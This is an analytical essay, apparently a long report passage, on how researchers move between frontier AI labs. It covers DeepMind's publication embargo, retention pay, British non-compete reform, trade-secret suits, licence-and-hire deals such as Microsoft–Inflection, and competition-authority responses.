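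Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki Data, said the decline in DeepMind's hiring position coincided with these rules, and his researchers think the rules may have weakened one of its main attractions. But DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures had probably been falling since 2023, well before the embargo. The leavers' destinations don't fit this explanation well either, since 39% went to Anthropic or OpenAI, and neither company publishes the methods behind its best models. A pre-training researcher who mainly wanted to publish would gain little by moving to either, though a safety researcher might gain more, since Anthropic publishes a good deal of safety research.

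The embargo was probably one sign of a larger change that did bother people. "Suddenly they were asked to build products for Google," a former DeepMind engineer told Nolan about colleagues who had joined before 2023 expecting a research lab. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the researchers behind the original AlphaFold2 paper over the preceding year. Some went to projects related to Gemini, and others to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who all worked on AlphaFold, chose Anthropic that summer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently said the company intended to do more in biology.

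Even so, Zeki found DeepMind gaining ground over the past year in machine learning for science and in robotics. It seems to be replacing some of the scientists it loses, though the replacements may not have the same freedom to choose their own problems.

### The leading team and the mission

Researchers want to work where the best models are built, partly because they learn more there and partly because success helps their careers. A lab that falls behind can lose people, and those losses make it look less likely to catch up, which can lead more people to leave. According to Kahn, Gemini models often ranked outside the top five on benchmark leaderboards in June 2026, and staff Nolan interviewed said Google's position in the race was one source of their frustration. Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, responded that talent was moving between all the leading labs and that Google won its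 fair share.

Companies talk about mission more than any other motive. When Meta offered enormous pay packages in the summer of 2025, Amodei said that several Anthropic employees "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg", Meta's chief executive, and that Meta was trying to buy something that could not be bought, "alignment with the mission". Altman said Meta had hired a few great people from OpenAI but none of its best. Both men were recruiting at the time and had reason to tell their remaining employees that the ones who mattered had stayed. Jackson, who reports these remarks, adds that mission often matters more than money to young researchers, but cites no survey to support this claim.

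Asking researchers why they moved would give stronger evidence, but the labs publish no exit interviews, and there seems to be no survey that asks people who changed frontier labs to rank their reasons. Public statements are less reliable because people who leave rarely want to offend a former employer or say that they left for the money. Statements of principle are more informative when the speaker gives something up, as some of those who resigned over Google's Pentagon deal may have done.

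Refusing Meta's offers also turned out to be less of a sacrifice than it sounded. An Anthropic engineer who held 2024 options in the summer of 2025 would see them be worth 64 times their exercise price within eighteen months. Staff who believed in the company's mission presumably also believed in its prospects, so loyalty and self-interest were both reasons to stay. The two motives will be easier to tell apart now that Anthropic's shares are listed. If it continues to attract people from DeepMind, its mission or the quality of its models will have to explain more of the movement.

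### Retention pay and the refusal to match

Google has tried to keep its leading researchers with a special class of stock options that vest faster than usual, which Kahn says it adopted in response to offers such as Meta's. Faster vesting makes leaving more expensive at first, but the effect ends sooner. A $12 million grant pays $3 million a year if it vests over four years and $6 million a year if it vests over two. The larger annual payment is harder for a rival to beat, but after two years the researcher gives up nothing from the grant by leaving. The company then has to make another grant or accept the risk that the researcher will leave. Kahn thinks Shazeer and Jumper, who both left, probably held these options.

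Anthropic refused to match Meta's offers to individuals. Amodei said that doing so would breach the company's principles of fairness, and that nobody should earn ten times more than an equally skilled colleague because Zuckerberg "throws a dart at a dart board and hits your name." There is also a practical argument for refusing. If a company matches outside offers, every employee has a reason to seek one, and colleagues who hear about a large raise will want the same. A fixed pay scale avoids this, but the company loses some people.

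Anthropic reportedly lost at least two engineers to Meta that summer, though far fewer than it might have under the policy. The policy alone is unlikely to explain this, because Anthropic's fast-rising shares also gave staff a reason to stay. A company with flat equity would probably lose many more people by refusing to match Meta's offers. Now that Anthropic has listed, it is closer to that position. Its prospectus includes failing to keep key staff among the risks to investors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, though most companies include a similar warning.

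### Non-compete clauses and paid notice

Legal limits on moving depend on where a researcher works. California does not enforce non-compete clauses, so a researcher there can leave Google and start at OpenAI the next working day. In Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters, an employer can enforce one if it goes no further than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information. British law sets no maximum length or salary threshold for these clauses and does not generally require employers to pay people during the restriction, according to Goodwin Procter's *UK Non-Competes* (2026).

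British employers can also put a departing employee on garden leave. The person has resigned but stays on the payroll through the notice period, at home, and may not work for anyone else. A non-compete clause normally takes effect when the employment ends. Reports about DeepMind do not always separate the two, and for the researcher the effect is the same. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* reported that the lab used its paid restrictions, which can last a year, especially for people on key projects such as Gemini. (Some of DeepMind's British contracts also barred people from criticising Google for life, a term it has since softened for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*.)

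The restriction has delayed Jumper's start at Anthropic until 2027, but it has not stopped him from leaving Google. The delay keeps his knowledge from a competitor for at least six months, a period in which the leading labs each release several models. Anthropic was willing to wait for a Nobel laureate, but lesser-known researchers may find no one who will. "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" a former DeepMind employee asked Business Insider. The restriction may therefore hold mid-level researchers more firmly than the stars it was presumably written for.

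Non-compete clauses can keep people from changing jobs even when a court would reject them. The losing side in an English court generally pays the winner's legal costs, and around half of respondents to a YouGov survey thought their employer would be likely to enforce a non-compete, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025). About 5 million employees in Great Britain have such a clause, typically for around six months. The clauses are most common among high earners, and more than 40% of people paid £100,000 or more have one.

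### Reform in Britain

British governments have considered changing this law since 2016 but have never done so. After a consultation that opened in 2020, the government promised in May 2023 to cap non-competes at three months, but it lost the 2024 election before legislating (Mondaq, *Government Announces Reform To Non-competes In Employment Contracts*, 2026). The working paper of November 2025 reopened the question with four main options: a cap on length, a complete ban, a ban below a certain salary, and a ban below a certain salary combined with a cap on length above it.

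In September 2026, tech founders and investors wrote to the government asking for limits on non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave. On 9 October the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation, which he called the "Bosman ruling for the innovation sector", according to Mishcon de Reya's *The Government Renews Its Pledge To Restrict Non-compete Clauses* (2026). The Bosman ruling was a 1995 European judgment that let footballers change clubs at the end of a contract without a transfer fee. In the autumn Budget, the government confirmed the plan and said it would apply across the whole economy. It did not specify whether there would be a ban, a cap or a salary threshold, when the law would start, or whether it would cover existing contracts, according to A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026). The government intends to consult again and set out its detailed position in early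 2027.

The choice between these options matters to DeepMind's staff because a ban that applied only below a salary threshold would not help them. They earn far more than any threshold under discussion. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) supports combining such a ban with a limit on how long noncompetes can last for people above the threshold. Under the three-month limit proposed in 2023, a researcher now bound for a year could start a new job nine months sooner.

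That holds only if the law also covers garden leave. Some employers lengthened their notice periods after the 2023 announcement, and DeepMind could probably impose much the same delay by doing so too. The government has promised to look at "restrictive practices" more widely, which might prevent this. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *PM Announces Plans To Restrict The Use Of Non-competes* (2026) suggests a limit on notice periods as one possibility. Burnham's complaint that workers are left unpaid while they wait does not apply to DeepMind, which reportedly pays them in full. The complaint about start-ups is better supported. CMA research into foundation models, the large general-purpose models that frontier labs build, found that access to skilled people can be a major barrier for new companies.

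Employers mostly oppose a ban. Mishcon de Reya's clients told the firm that a ban would harm young companies in particular, and that they would prefer a cap of six or twelve months if the law had to change. A start-up that can easily hire from rivals can also easily lose its own staff to them once it succeeds.

### Whether banning non-competes speeds movement and innovation

The idea that California's law on non-competes helped its technology industry comes largely from Ronald Gilson's *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), which compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the cluster of technology firms around Boston. Earlier writing had credited the Valley's success to its open, job-hopping culture. Gilson argued that this culture had a legal cause. Massachusetts enforced non-competes, but California had refused to since the nineteenth century, so its engineers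 could take what they knew to the next firm. His evidence was legal history and a comparison of two regions that differed in many other ways.

*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) used monthly interviews from the US Current Population Survey to measure how often college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers. Those in Silicon Valley did so about 40% more often than the sample average. Computer workers elsewhere in California moved about as often as those in the Valley, which suggests that the state's ban on non-competes played some part. Outside the computer industry, however, Californians changed jobs no more often than other Americans. A ban on non-competes therefore seems to matter mainly where people already have reason to move quickly between firms, as they do in frontier AI.

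Michigan provided something closer to an experiment in 1985, when it repealed, apparently by accident, an old ban on non-competes as part of a wider antitrust reform. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) used patent records to compare inventors' job changes in Michigan with those in states that still refused to enforce non-competes. Michigan inventors became about 8% less likely to move, relative to the others. The effect was stronger for inventors who specialised in narrow technical fields and for those whose skills were tied to one firm. Researchers who train frontier models are narrow specialists, so the effect on them may be larger than 8%. However, patent records miss inventors who stop patenting after they move.

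The evidence on how non-competes affect innovation is more mixed than the evidence on movement. The Department for Business and Trade cites a US Federal Trade Commission estimate that a US ban on non-competes would produce 8,500 more new businesses a year, an increase of 2.7%, and raise patenting by 20% to 34%. The Commission also found that spending on research and development might not change or might fall by up to 8.1%, as companies became less willing to pay for knowledge that departing employees could take with them. Research from 2019 linked average enforcement of non-competes to 14% more training in new skills than no enforcement.

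The findings that favour a ban on non-competes probably apply to frontier labs. They invest heavily in California without non-competes, so the fear of losing people has plainly not stopped them. Whether a ban is desirable also depends on the outcome one wants. Faster spread of knowledge helps rivals catch up and may speed up the whole field, which a government seeking growth would welcome but anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast would not.

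### Trade-secret suits

A company that cannot stop someone from joining a rival can still sue if that person takes its trade secrets. A trade secret is information, such as source code, that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has tried to keep secret. Trade-secret law does not stop people from using their general skill and experience. In AI research, the two are hard to tell apart, and Goodwin Procter cites this difficulty as a reason English courts sometimes allow a non-compete when a confidentiality clause would not be enough.

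Elon Musk's xAI brought the most prominent case between AI labs. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer, and a month later it sued OpenAI, alleging that eight former employees had taken source code for xAI's Grok chatbot and other confidential material when they left to work there. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*.

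The amended complaint focused on Li, and on 15 June the judge dismissed that too, this time permanently, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. Asking a job candidate about past work is not inducement, according to the account of the ruling in The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*. OpenAI called the suit harassment and said in its filings that xAI was "hemorrhaging talent".

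The ruling makes it hard to win a case against a hiring lab without evidence of what the lab's own staff did. Interviews for research jobs consist largely of questions about past work, so a stricter rule would have threatened ordinary recruiting. Individual engineers have less protection. Li, who denies wrongdoing, still faced xAI's separate suit after OpenAI had won. The prospect of a personal lawsuit may make others careful about which files they keep, even if it does not change where they work.

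## New ventures and deals that move whole teams

xAI's lawsuits concerned individual engineers. Spin-outs and licence-and-hire deals can take a whole group out of a company at once. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, uses the trade's word "neolabs" for the AI start-ups of the past two years that aim at the frontier, many of them the work of veterans of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic (which itself began as a spin-out of OpenAI).

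### How a spin-out starts

David Silver worked for years at DeepMind on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. In early 2024, long before he left, Heather Gorham, a partner at the venture capital firm Flying Fish, approached him so that her firm could invest early if he ever started a company.

British company records show that George Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur and friend of Silver's, set up Ineffable Intelligence in November 2025. Silver became a director in January 2026, after officially leaving DeepMind. A month later Rose no longer had significant control of the shares, and in July he left the board. Lab employees can rarely run a competing company openly, so Rose's help with the paperwork probably saved Silver some time.

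Flying Fish was the first to invest. In April, Ineffable raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion in a seed round, a new company's first large sale of shares, according to Quartz (2026). The venture firms Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round, and Google, the chipmaker Nvidia and a British government fund also took part. If the valuation includes the new money, the investors received about 22% of the company. Ineffable had no product or revenue, so they had to rely on Silver's record and a guess about who would join him.

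In September, ten months after Rose had registered the company, Ineffable confirmed six new "cofounders". Four came from DeepMind, and three of those had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the 2019 system that beat top players of the video game StarCraft II. A start-up can grant the title "cofounder" without spending money, and it gives a recruit standing that a large lab can't easily match. Gorham, one of the six, had also helped to secure a deal for computing power with Google Cloud, which the companies announced in July.

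Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop went through the same steps faster. It launched on 5 August 2026 and closed its $1.2 billion round within four months, or about $28 million for each of its 43 employees. Dean (2026) writes in *Our Seed Round* that thousands of people applied within 24 hours and that the founders held more than 400 interviews before they had an office. The company wants to automate the research cycle of proposing a hypothesis, running an experiment, evaluating the result and learning from it, starting with machine learning. Dean reports more than 5,000 automated improvement loops so far. He also claims that his staff are at least ten times as productive per person as those he has seen elsewhere, but he doesn't say how he measured this.

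Discovery Loop did not disclose its valuation, according to Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026). In September, Mint's *AI Startup Discovery Loop, founded by former Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean* relayed a Business Insider report that the company was seeking new funding at a $50 billion valuation, weeks after seeking $1 billion at about $10 billion. The company had nothing on sale at either point, and the fivefold rise probably reflects competition among investors more than the company's progress.

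### When the old employer invests

Google invested in both companies. It also supplies Discovery Loop's cloud computing for the first year, according to *Four Top Google Scientists Are Leaving to Start Their Own AI Company* (Small, 2026). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the two companies would also collaborate on a research framework for machine-learning systems.

Google shares in any rise in the start-up's value, as it has with its stake in Anthropic, and some of the money it invests may come back as payments for cloud computing. The joint research keeps its engineers in touch with Dean and Ghemawat, who built much of the infrastructure those engineers use. Discovery Loop gets chips without queuing for them, and a founding investor is presumably less likely to sue it over trade secrets.

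Google is planning an incubator for former employees, according to The Next Web's *Google taps its alumni network for a new AI startup incubator*, which describes it as a way to stay close to capable people and whatever they build next. The drawback is that supporting people who leave makes leaving look easier to those who stay, and the new companies will want to hire some of them.

An investor also has much less say than an employer. The CMA found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic's commercial policy, mainly because their computing and distribution agreements were not exclusive, according to the law firm Weil. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Dean told the New York Times that it might make decisions against its purely financial interests. Google may profit from Discovery Loop's success,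 but it can no longer assign Dean or Vinyals to fix a problem with Gemini.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati's company shows how quickly a spin-out can lose the people who made it valuable. Murati took 20 colleagues from OpenAI, according to The Decoder, and in July 2025 investors put in about $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. Meta had reportedly offered about $1 billion for the whole company, which is oddly low given that valuation. The Next Web (2026) reported that Murati refused and that Meta then began recruiting her founding team one by one. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, joined Meta late in 2025.

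In January 2026 Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz left Mira Murati's startup and returned to OpenAI. The two companies gave conflicting accounts of Zoph's exit. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) relays a report that Murati told staff she had fired him for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, wrote to her staff that Zoph had told Murati on a Monday he was considering leaving, that Murati fired him that Wednesday, and that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns. Simo also said the hiring had been in progress for several weeks. Neither company published evidence about the alleged conduct, and both had an interest in how the exit was perceived.

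Kahn and Goldman suggest several reasons why neolabs struggle to keep people. They can't pay many employees as much cash as Meta or Google can. Their shares are riskier and harder to sell. They may have trouble buying enough chips, and people who are used to frequent releases may dislike working for a company with no product. An anonymous former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that money mattered most. The researcher also guessed that Simo saw a chance to damage Thinking Machines' fundraising, since investors dislike seeing founders leave.

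By May, 13 of the 42 founding staff had left, including three of the six co-founders, according to a Business Insider review reposted by newscontroller (2026). Over the 15 months since launch, that is an exit rate of about 26% a year, compared with about 18% at OpenAI and 20% at Meta in SignalFire's earlier figures. The rate is high but does not amount to a collapse. These numbers do not support The Next Web's statement in April that the company had lost most of the team it was built around, and The Next Web itself counted only nine departures.

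Business Insider linked the departures to very large offers, some worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years, and to early employees receiving the first portion of their equity. The equity explanation fits the spring departures better than January's, because Zoph and his colleagues left about eleven months after the public launch. A standard one-year wait for equity would not have ended by then unless their grants dated from the company's first preparations in 2024.

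Thinking Machines has recovered a good deal since then and has grown to more than 150 people. Its chief technology officer is Soumith Chintala, from Meta, and its chief scientist is John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who came from Anthropic, according to Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup’s A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026). In July it released Inkling, its first model for general use, and let developers download and modify it. The company acknowledged that Inkling was not the strongest model available, according to Ghaffary's *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (2026). Its revenue comes from Tinker, a tool for adapting existing models to customers' own tasks. A successor, Inkling 2 Small, followed on 5 November, according to Sacra.

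In early November, Thinking Machines Lab was close to completing a new funding round. *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), citing Business Insider, described a $5 billion round led by the venture firm Accel, at a valuation of $40 billion before the new money. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reported that Nvidia was expected to supply about half of a $5 billion to $6 billion round. That valuation is more than three times the 2025 figure but below the $50 billion the company was seeking before the January departures. The departures may explain part of the shortfall, though there was a year of other news between the two figures. Thinking Machines still attracted investors, even though it had lost half its co-founders and has yet to produce a frontier model.

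### How a licence-and-hire deal works

Meta recruited Murati's staff individually and paid her investors nothing. In a licence-and-hire deal, by contrast, the start-up's owners agree to the hiring and receive money. The most detailed public account of such a deal is the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), although the CMA removed the sums from the published version.

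Inflection was a two-year-old company that trained its own models and ran a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 it and Microsoft made an arrangement with five parts:

- Job offers: Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team, including its co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan.
- Licence: Microsoft paid for the right to use Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on that date. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection still owned the technology and could license it to others.
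- Waiver: Microsoft paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring.
- Credit: Microsoft enlarged an existing line of credit and lifted restrictions on how Inflection could spend it.
- Transition help: some of the people who had moved gave Inflection technical support for a time.

The money goes mainly to the start-up and its shareholders, while the people who move negotiate their own pay with the new employer. A founder who holds many shares gains from both. An employee who receives no offer keeps a job at a company that has just lost its leaders, and gains from the deal only if the payment reaches ordinary shareholders. The start-up also keeps its name, product and customers. Microsoft told the CMA it had no use for Pi's users or trademark because it already had its own chatbot, Copilot.

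The structure avoids the usual American merger review because the start-up's shares don't change hands and it still owns its technology. The Clayton Act covers acquisitions of shares or assets, and companies must normally notify the authorities before deals worth more than $133.9 million, according to Mondaq's *US Antitrust Regulators Concerned With “acqui-hiring” In The Tech Sector*. The start-up's employees are free to resign and work elsewhere, so the buyer can have the team at work within days, while an ordinary acquisition could take months.

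### Google and Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, both Google researchers, founded Character.AI after leaving Google in 2021. The company ran chatbots that imitated fictional characters and celebrities. It trained its own models, which was expensive for a company whose users mostly paid nothing. In August 2024 Google bought a non-exclusive licence to its language-model technology and hired Shazeer, De Freitas and about 30 of its roughly 130 employees. Google's payment let investors sell their shares at a valuation of $2.5 billion, two and a half times the company's 2023 valuation.

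Character.AI kept its service and its remaining staff, but it had lost the group that trained its models and came to rely on models that other developers had built. Google gained a co-leader for Gemini. (Whether he improved Gemini is a separate question.)

Shazeer stayed at Google for 22 months before announcing his move to OpenAI in June 2026. Most of what Google had paid for did not bind him to the company. Google can use the licence without him, and Character.AI's shareholders, including Shazeer, could keep their money if he left. His only financial reasons to stay were his pay and unvested shares at Google, and the deal had already made him rich enough to do without them. OpenAI hired him directly, so it did not have to pay a start-up or its investors.

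### Four similar deals

Three of the deals below, involving Inflection, Windsurf and Adept, follow the same pattern. MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* (2024) gives the price of Microsoft's deal, and The National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust* gives the terms of Google's deal with Windsurf, which makes AI coding tools. The figure for Adept, which built agents that operate software, comes from press reports. Meta's deal with Scale AI, which prepares training data, is usually listed with these three, but it was different because Meta bought 49% of the company in non-voting shares.

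| Deal | Reported price | Who moved | What the buyer gained | What became of the start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Almost the whole team, including Suleyman and Simonyan | Suleyman became head of Microsoft AI, Simonyan its chief scientist | Kept Pi and concentrated on business customers |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | About $330 million | David Luan, the chief executive, and about two-thirds of the staff | Luan set up an Amazon lab to develop agents | Carried on with a small team |
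| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $14.3 billion for 49% | Alexandr Wang, the chief executive, and a small group | Wang became Meta's chief AI officer | Appointed a new chief executive and cut 14% of its staff within weeks |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and several researchers | A coding team for DeepMind | Cognition, another maker of coding tools, bought the rest days later |

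The companies left behind fared very differently. Windsurf's remaining staff and product went to a company that was reportedly discussing a $75 billion valuation in November 2026, according to Newcomer's *VC Funding Keeps Flowing as Nvidia Whiplash & Market Gyrations*. Inflection and Adept survived but stopped competing to build leading models. Such deals continue, and Newcomer reported that Amazon had just made one with the start-up Decart.

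### What competition authorities have done

The British decision on Microsoft and Inflection went furthest in treating the hiring of a team as a merger. Under British law the CMA can review a deal only if two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct, which usually means that one company has bought another. The CMA reasoned that an AI model soon goes out of date without continued development, so the team that develops it is the core of the business. It concluded that hiring a team with relevant know-how may count as a merger, even without acquiring other assets.

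It also had to show that the companies' combined share of a market was large enough. It counted visits to chatbot websites in Britain, and included ChatGPT on Microsoft's side because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI. That put the combined share above 25%, though Inflection contributed no more than 5 percentage points.

The CMA then cleared the deal on 4 September 2024. Pi had few users and had failed to keep new ones. Its main distinction was emotional intelligence, which competitors could readily copy if customers came to value it. None of the business customers that had considered Inflection's models saw any advantage in them over those of established suppliers. The decision still showed other companies that hiring a team can lead to a merger review.

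American officials have mostly made statements so far. In January 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said the agency was starting to look closely at these deals and might issue guidance. The next month, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal called them "de facto mergers" in a letter to the authorities. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division called them a "red flag". The European Commission also can't review many deals below its thresholds, so it has encouraged member states to refer them to it.

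An American case may come from the chip industry. In a deal worth about $17 billion to $20 billion, Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running trained models, and hired its founder and several executives. The Justice Department is reportedly investigating whether the companies structured the deal to avoid review, and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to The National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq AI Deal*. Nvidia says the deal shows that the American system promotes innovation and rewards entrepreneurs.

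### Whether these deals reduce competition

Critics argue that the authorities should look at what changes hands in practice. David Wong proposes in the Yale Law Journal that "assets" in the Clayton Act should include people and their know-how, so that hiring a start-up's core team could break the law even if the company still exists on paper. The usual worry is that a dominant company removes a young rival before it becomes a serious competitor. Mark Meador, a commissioner at the Federal Trade Commission, raised a different concern, that companies may hire people mainly to keep them away from competitors.

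The case for the deals is that many of these start-ups could not have kept up anyway. Training models costs more each year, and a payment from a larger company lets investors recover their money and fund someone else. The researchers also get the compute they lacked. The CMA's finding that Inflection would have struggled to win customers from its competitors supports this view. Windsurf is weaker evidence, because Google split up a company that another buyer wanted.

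Much therefore depends on what the start-up would have done without the deal, which is hard to prove for a company two or three years old. The CMA's case-by-case approach seems better than a general rule. But a start-up with few customers will nearly always look like a weak competitor, so the authorities may clear a long series of small deals that together leave a few large companies with most of the experienced teams.

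Blocking licence-and-hire deals also would not stop a large company from recruiting the same people one at a time, as Meta did at Thinking Machines. No merger law would clearly apply, the start-up's investors would receive nothing, and the colleagues left behind would be no better off.

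## What a researcher takes along and what the old lab loses

In deals such as Microsoft's with Inflection, companies pay large sums for what a team knows. A researcher who changes labs takes along a smaller amount of the same kind of knowledge.

### Know-how that nobody writes down

A researcher who changes labs is not allowed to take code, documents or data, and a lab that suspects theft can sue, as xAI did. But researchers keep their skills and memories, which include a great deal that no paper or code repository contains. Economists call this unwritten know-how tacit knowledge. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) point out in *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer* that people learn it only by doing the work. A company without it therefore usually has to hire someone who has done the work elsewhere.

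Much of the knowledge researchers take along from model building is about what failed. Suppose a convincing test of one idea costs $5 million, and a new colleague who remembers those failures can rule out eight of the ten ideas a lab planned to try next. The lab saves $40 million and the months the tests would have taken, and it probably values the time more.

Experienced researchers also know which settings work at scale. Training a large model requires choosing many, including the learning rate (how far the model's internal numbers shift at each step), the mixture of data, and the number of examples the model processes at once. The best choice for each depends on the others and on the size of the model, so a setting copied from a paper often fails in a different setup. Someone who has trained several large models knows roughly where to start and can recognize the first signs of a failing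 run.

A researcher also knows which former colleagues are good. A paper with 200 authors doesn't show who solved the hard problem, but the researcher probably remembers, and can call that person with an offer.

The chip industry had the same problem decades ago. *Who Leaves, to Go Where, and Does It Matter* (Campbell, Ganco and colleagues, 2009) quotes Gordon Moore, a founder of Fairchild Semiconductor, on a group that left to start a competitor down the road and "took with them the 'recipes' for manufacturing we had developed". When Moore later started Intel, he made it extremely difficult for his own employees to do the same.

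Some know-how loses its value when a researcher changes labs. A trick that keeps one company's chip cluster running may not help on another's, and years of practice with internal software are of little use to a lab that doesn't have it.

### What one method is worth

Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on a training run, and one of its researchers finds a way to reach the same quality with 20% less compute. The lab can now save $200 million per run, or keep the $1 billion budget and get what would have cost $1.25 billion under the old method. A recruit who can rebuild the method from memory could save a rival that lacks it $200 million on its next run alone. Savings of this size make it easier to understand the $200 million to $500 million that Meta reportedly offered leading researchers in 2025 (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025, *AI Spillover is Different*).

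The total value depends on how long the rival would otherwise have taken to find the method itself, read about it, or hear of it from someone else. If the rival does two such runs a year, the method saves it $400 million for each year of that period. Any delay before the recruit can start work shortens the period.

| Time until the rival would have had the method anyway | Recruit starts at once | Recruit starts after 6 months | Recruit starts after 12 months |
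|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $200 million | $0 | $0 |
| 12 months | $400 million | $200 million | $0 |
| 24 months | $800 million | $600 million | $400 million |

Outsiders can't observe how long a lab's methods take to reach its rivals, because labs rarely disclose which methods they use or when they adopted them. DeepMind's six-month embargo on some papers and its paid non-competes give a rough idea of how long its managers think this takes. Neither policy would make much sense if rivals usually had the same methods within a few weeks. If rivals usually took several years, a six-month embargo would protect very little of the lead. A typical lag of six months to two years seems plausible, though these policies are weak evidence for it. The nearly equal scores of the best OpenAI and Anthropic models in November also suggest that leads are short, but two labs can reach the same score with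 different methods and budgets.

A lab's lead also depends on how quickly it finds new methods. Suppose the leading lab finds a method every six months that cuts compute by 20%, and its rival matches each one a year later. At any time the leader has two methods that the rival lacks. Together they cut its compute to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of what the rival needs, so the rival pays about $1.56 billion for a model that costs the leader $1 billion.

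Departures can shrink this lead in two ways. People who leave may tell the rival about each method after six months, so that the leader has only one method the rival lacks. Or the leader may keep its secrets but lose the people who find the methods, and so find only one a year. In either case, the rival's cost falls to $1.25 billion. The second case is worse for the old lab because its own progress slows until it replaces those people, whereas a leak doesn't slow it.

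### What the new employer gains

Patents offer one way to trace knowledge, since each patent must cite the earlier inventions it builds on. In *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer*, Song and colleagues looked for engineers who had patented first for an American chip company and later for one in Korea or Taiwan. They found 78 probable matches and kept 28 after checking for errors. These engineers had filed 72 patents before they moved and 82 afterwards. Song and colleagues compared the patents cited in the later filings with similar uncited patents from the same period, and found that the cited ones came from the engineers' former employers more often.

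Interviews in both countries suggested that such engineers had helped their new employers catch up. Korea received no American semiconductor patents in 1983 and 386 in 1997. Twenty-eight people can't have caused an increase that large, and both countries were also investing heavily. But the study does show that individual engineers carried specific technical knowledge to companies that lacked it.

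It is less clear whether the same happens between companies that are already strong. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003), a companion paper on engineers who left American firms for foreign ones, found that hiring was more likely to transfer knowledge when the new employer was less tied to its existing technical approach, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the company already knew, and when the engineer worked outside its core business.

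Most moves between frontier labs fail at least two of these conditions. A pre-training specialist who goes from Google to Anthropic joins a company that already knows a great deal about pre-training and treats it as core work. John Jumper's move fits the conditions better, because he brings expertise in protein structure to a company that is only beginning to expand in biology. This suggests that Anthropic may learn more new things from Jumper than from a better-placed Gemini engineer. It may still earn less from what it learns, because a small improvement to pre-training can be worth more money than a large improvement in a field with few customers.

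Two recent studies measure the gains from hiring AI staff across the wider economy. Wang and colleagues used more than 460 million job records to follow AI workers as they moved among about 16,000 American companies from 2010 to 2023. They estimated how a company's output depended on its own capital and labour and on the AI investments of the companies it hired from. The benefit from other companies' AI investments was two to three times as large as the equivalent benefit from older information technology. Companies gained when they hired from employers that had few layers of management and ran rapid experiments, but gained little when they hired from others.

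Wang and colleagues suggest this is because people in such companies see the whole process, from the data to the customer, and so learn more that applies elsewhere. All the frontier labs run experiments constantly, so most of their staff would presumably count as good recruits. The finding may matter more for a company that hires from a large lab where each person sees only a small part of the model.

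The other study, *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), drew on about 535 million employment records from 58 countries. It covers moves between publicly traded companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. The researchers classed a job as AI work if its title or description contained any of 213 terms. They scored each company with PageRank, the formula Google first used to rank web pages. A company scores highly when it attracts people from other high-scoring companies, so the measure reflects where recruits come from as well as how many there are.

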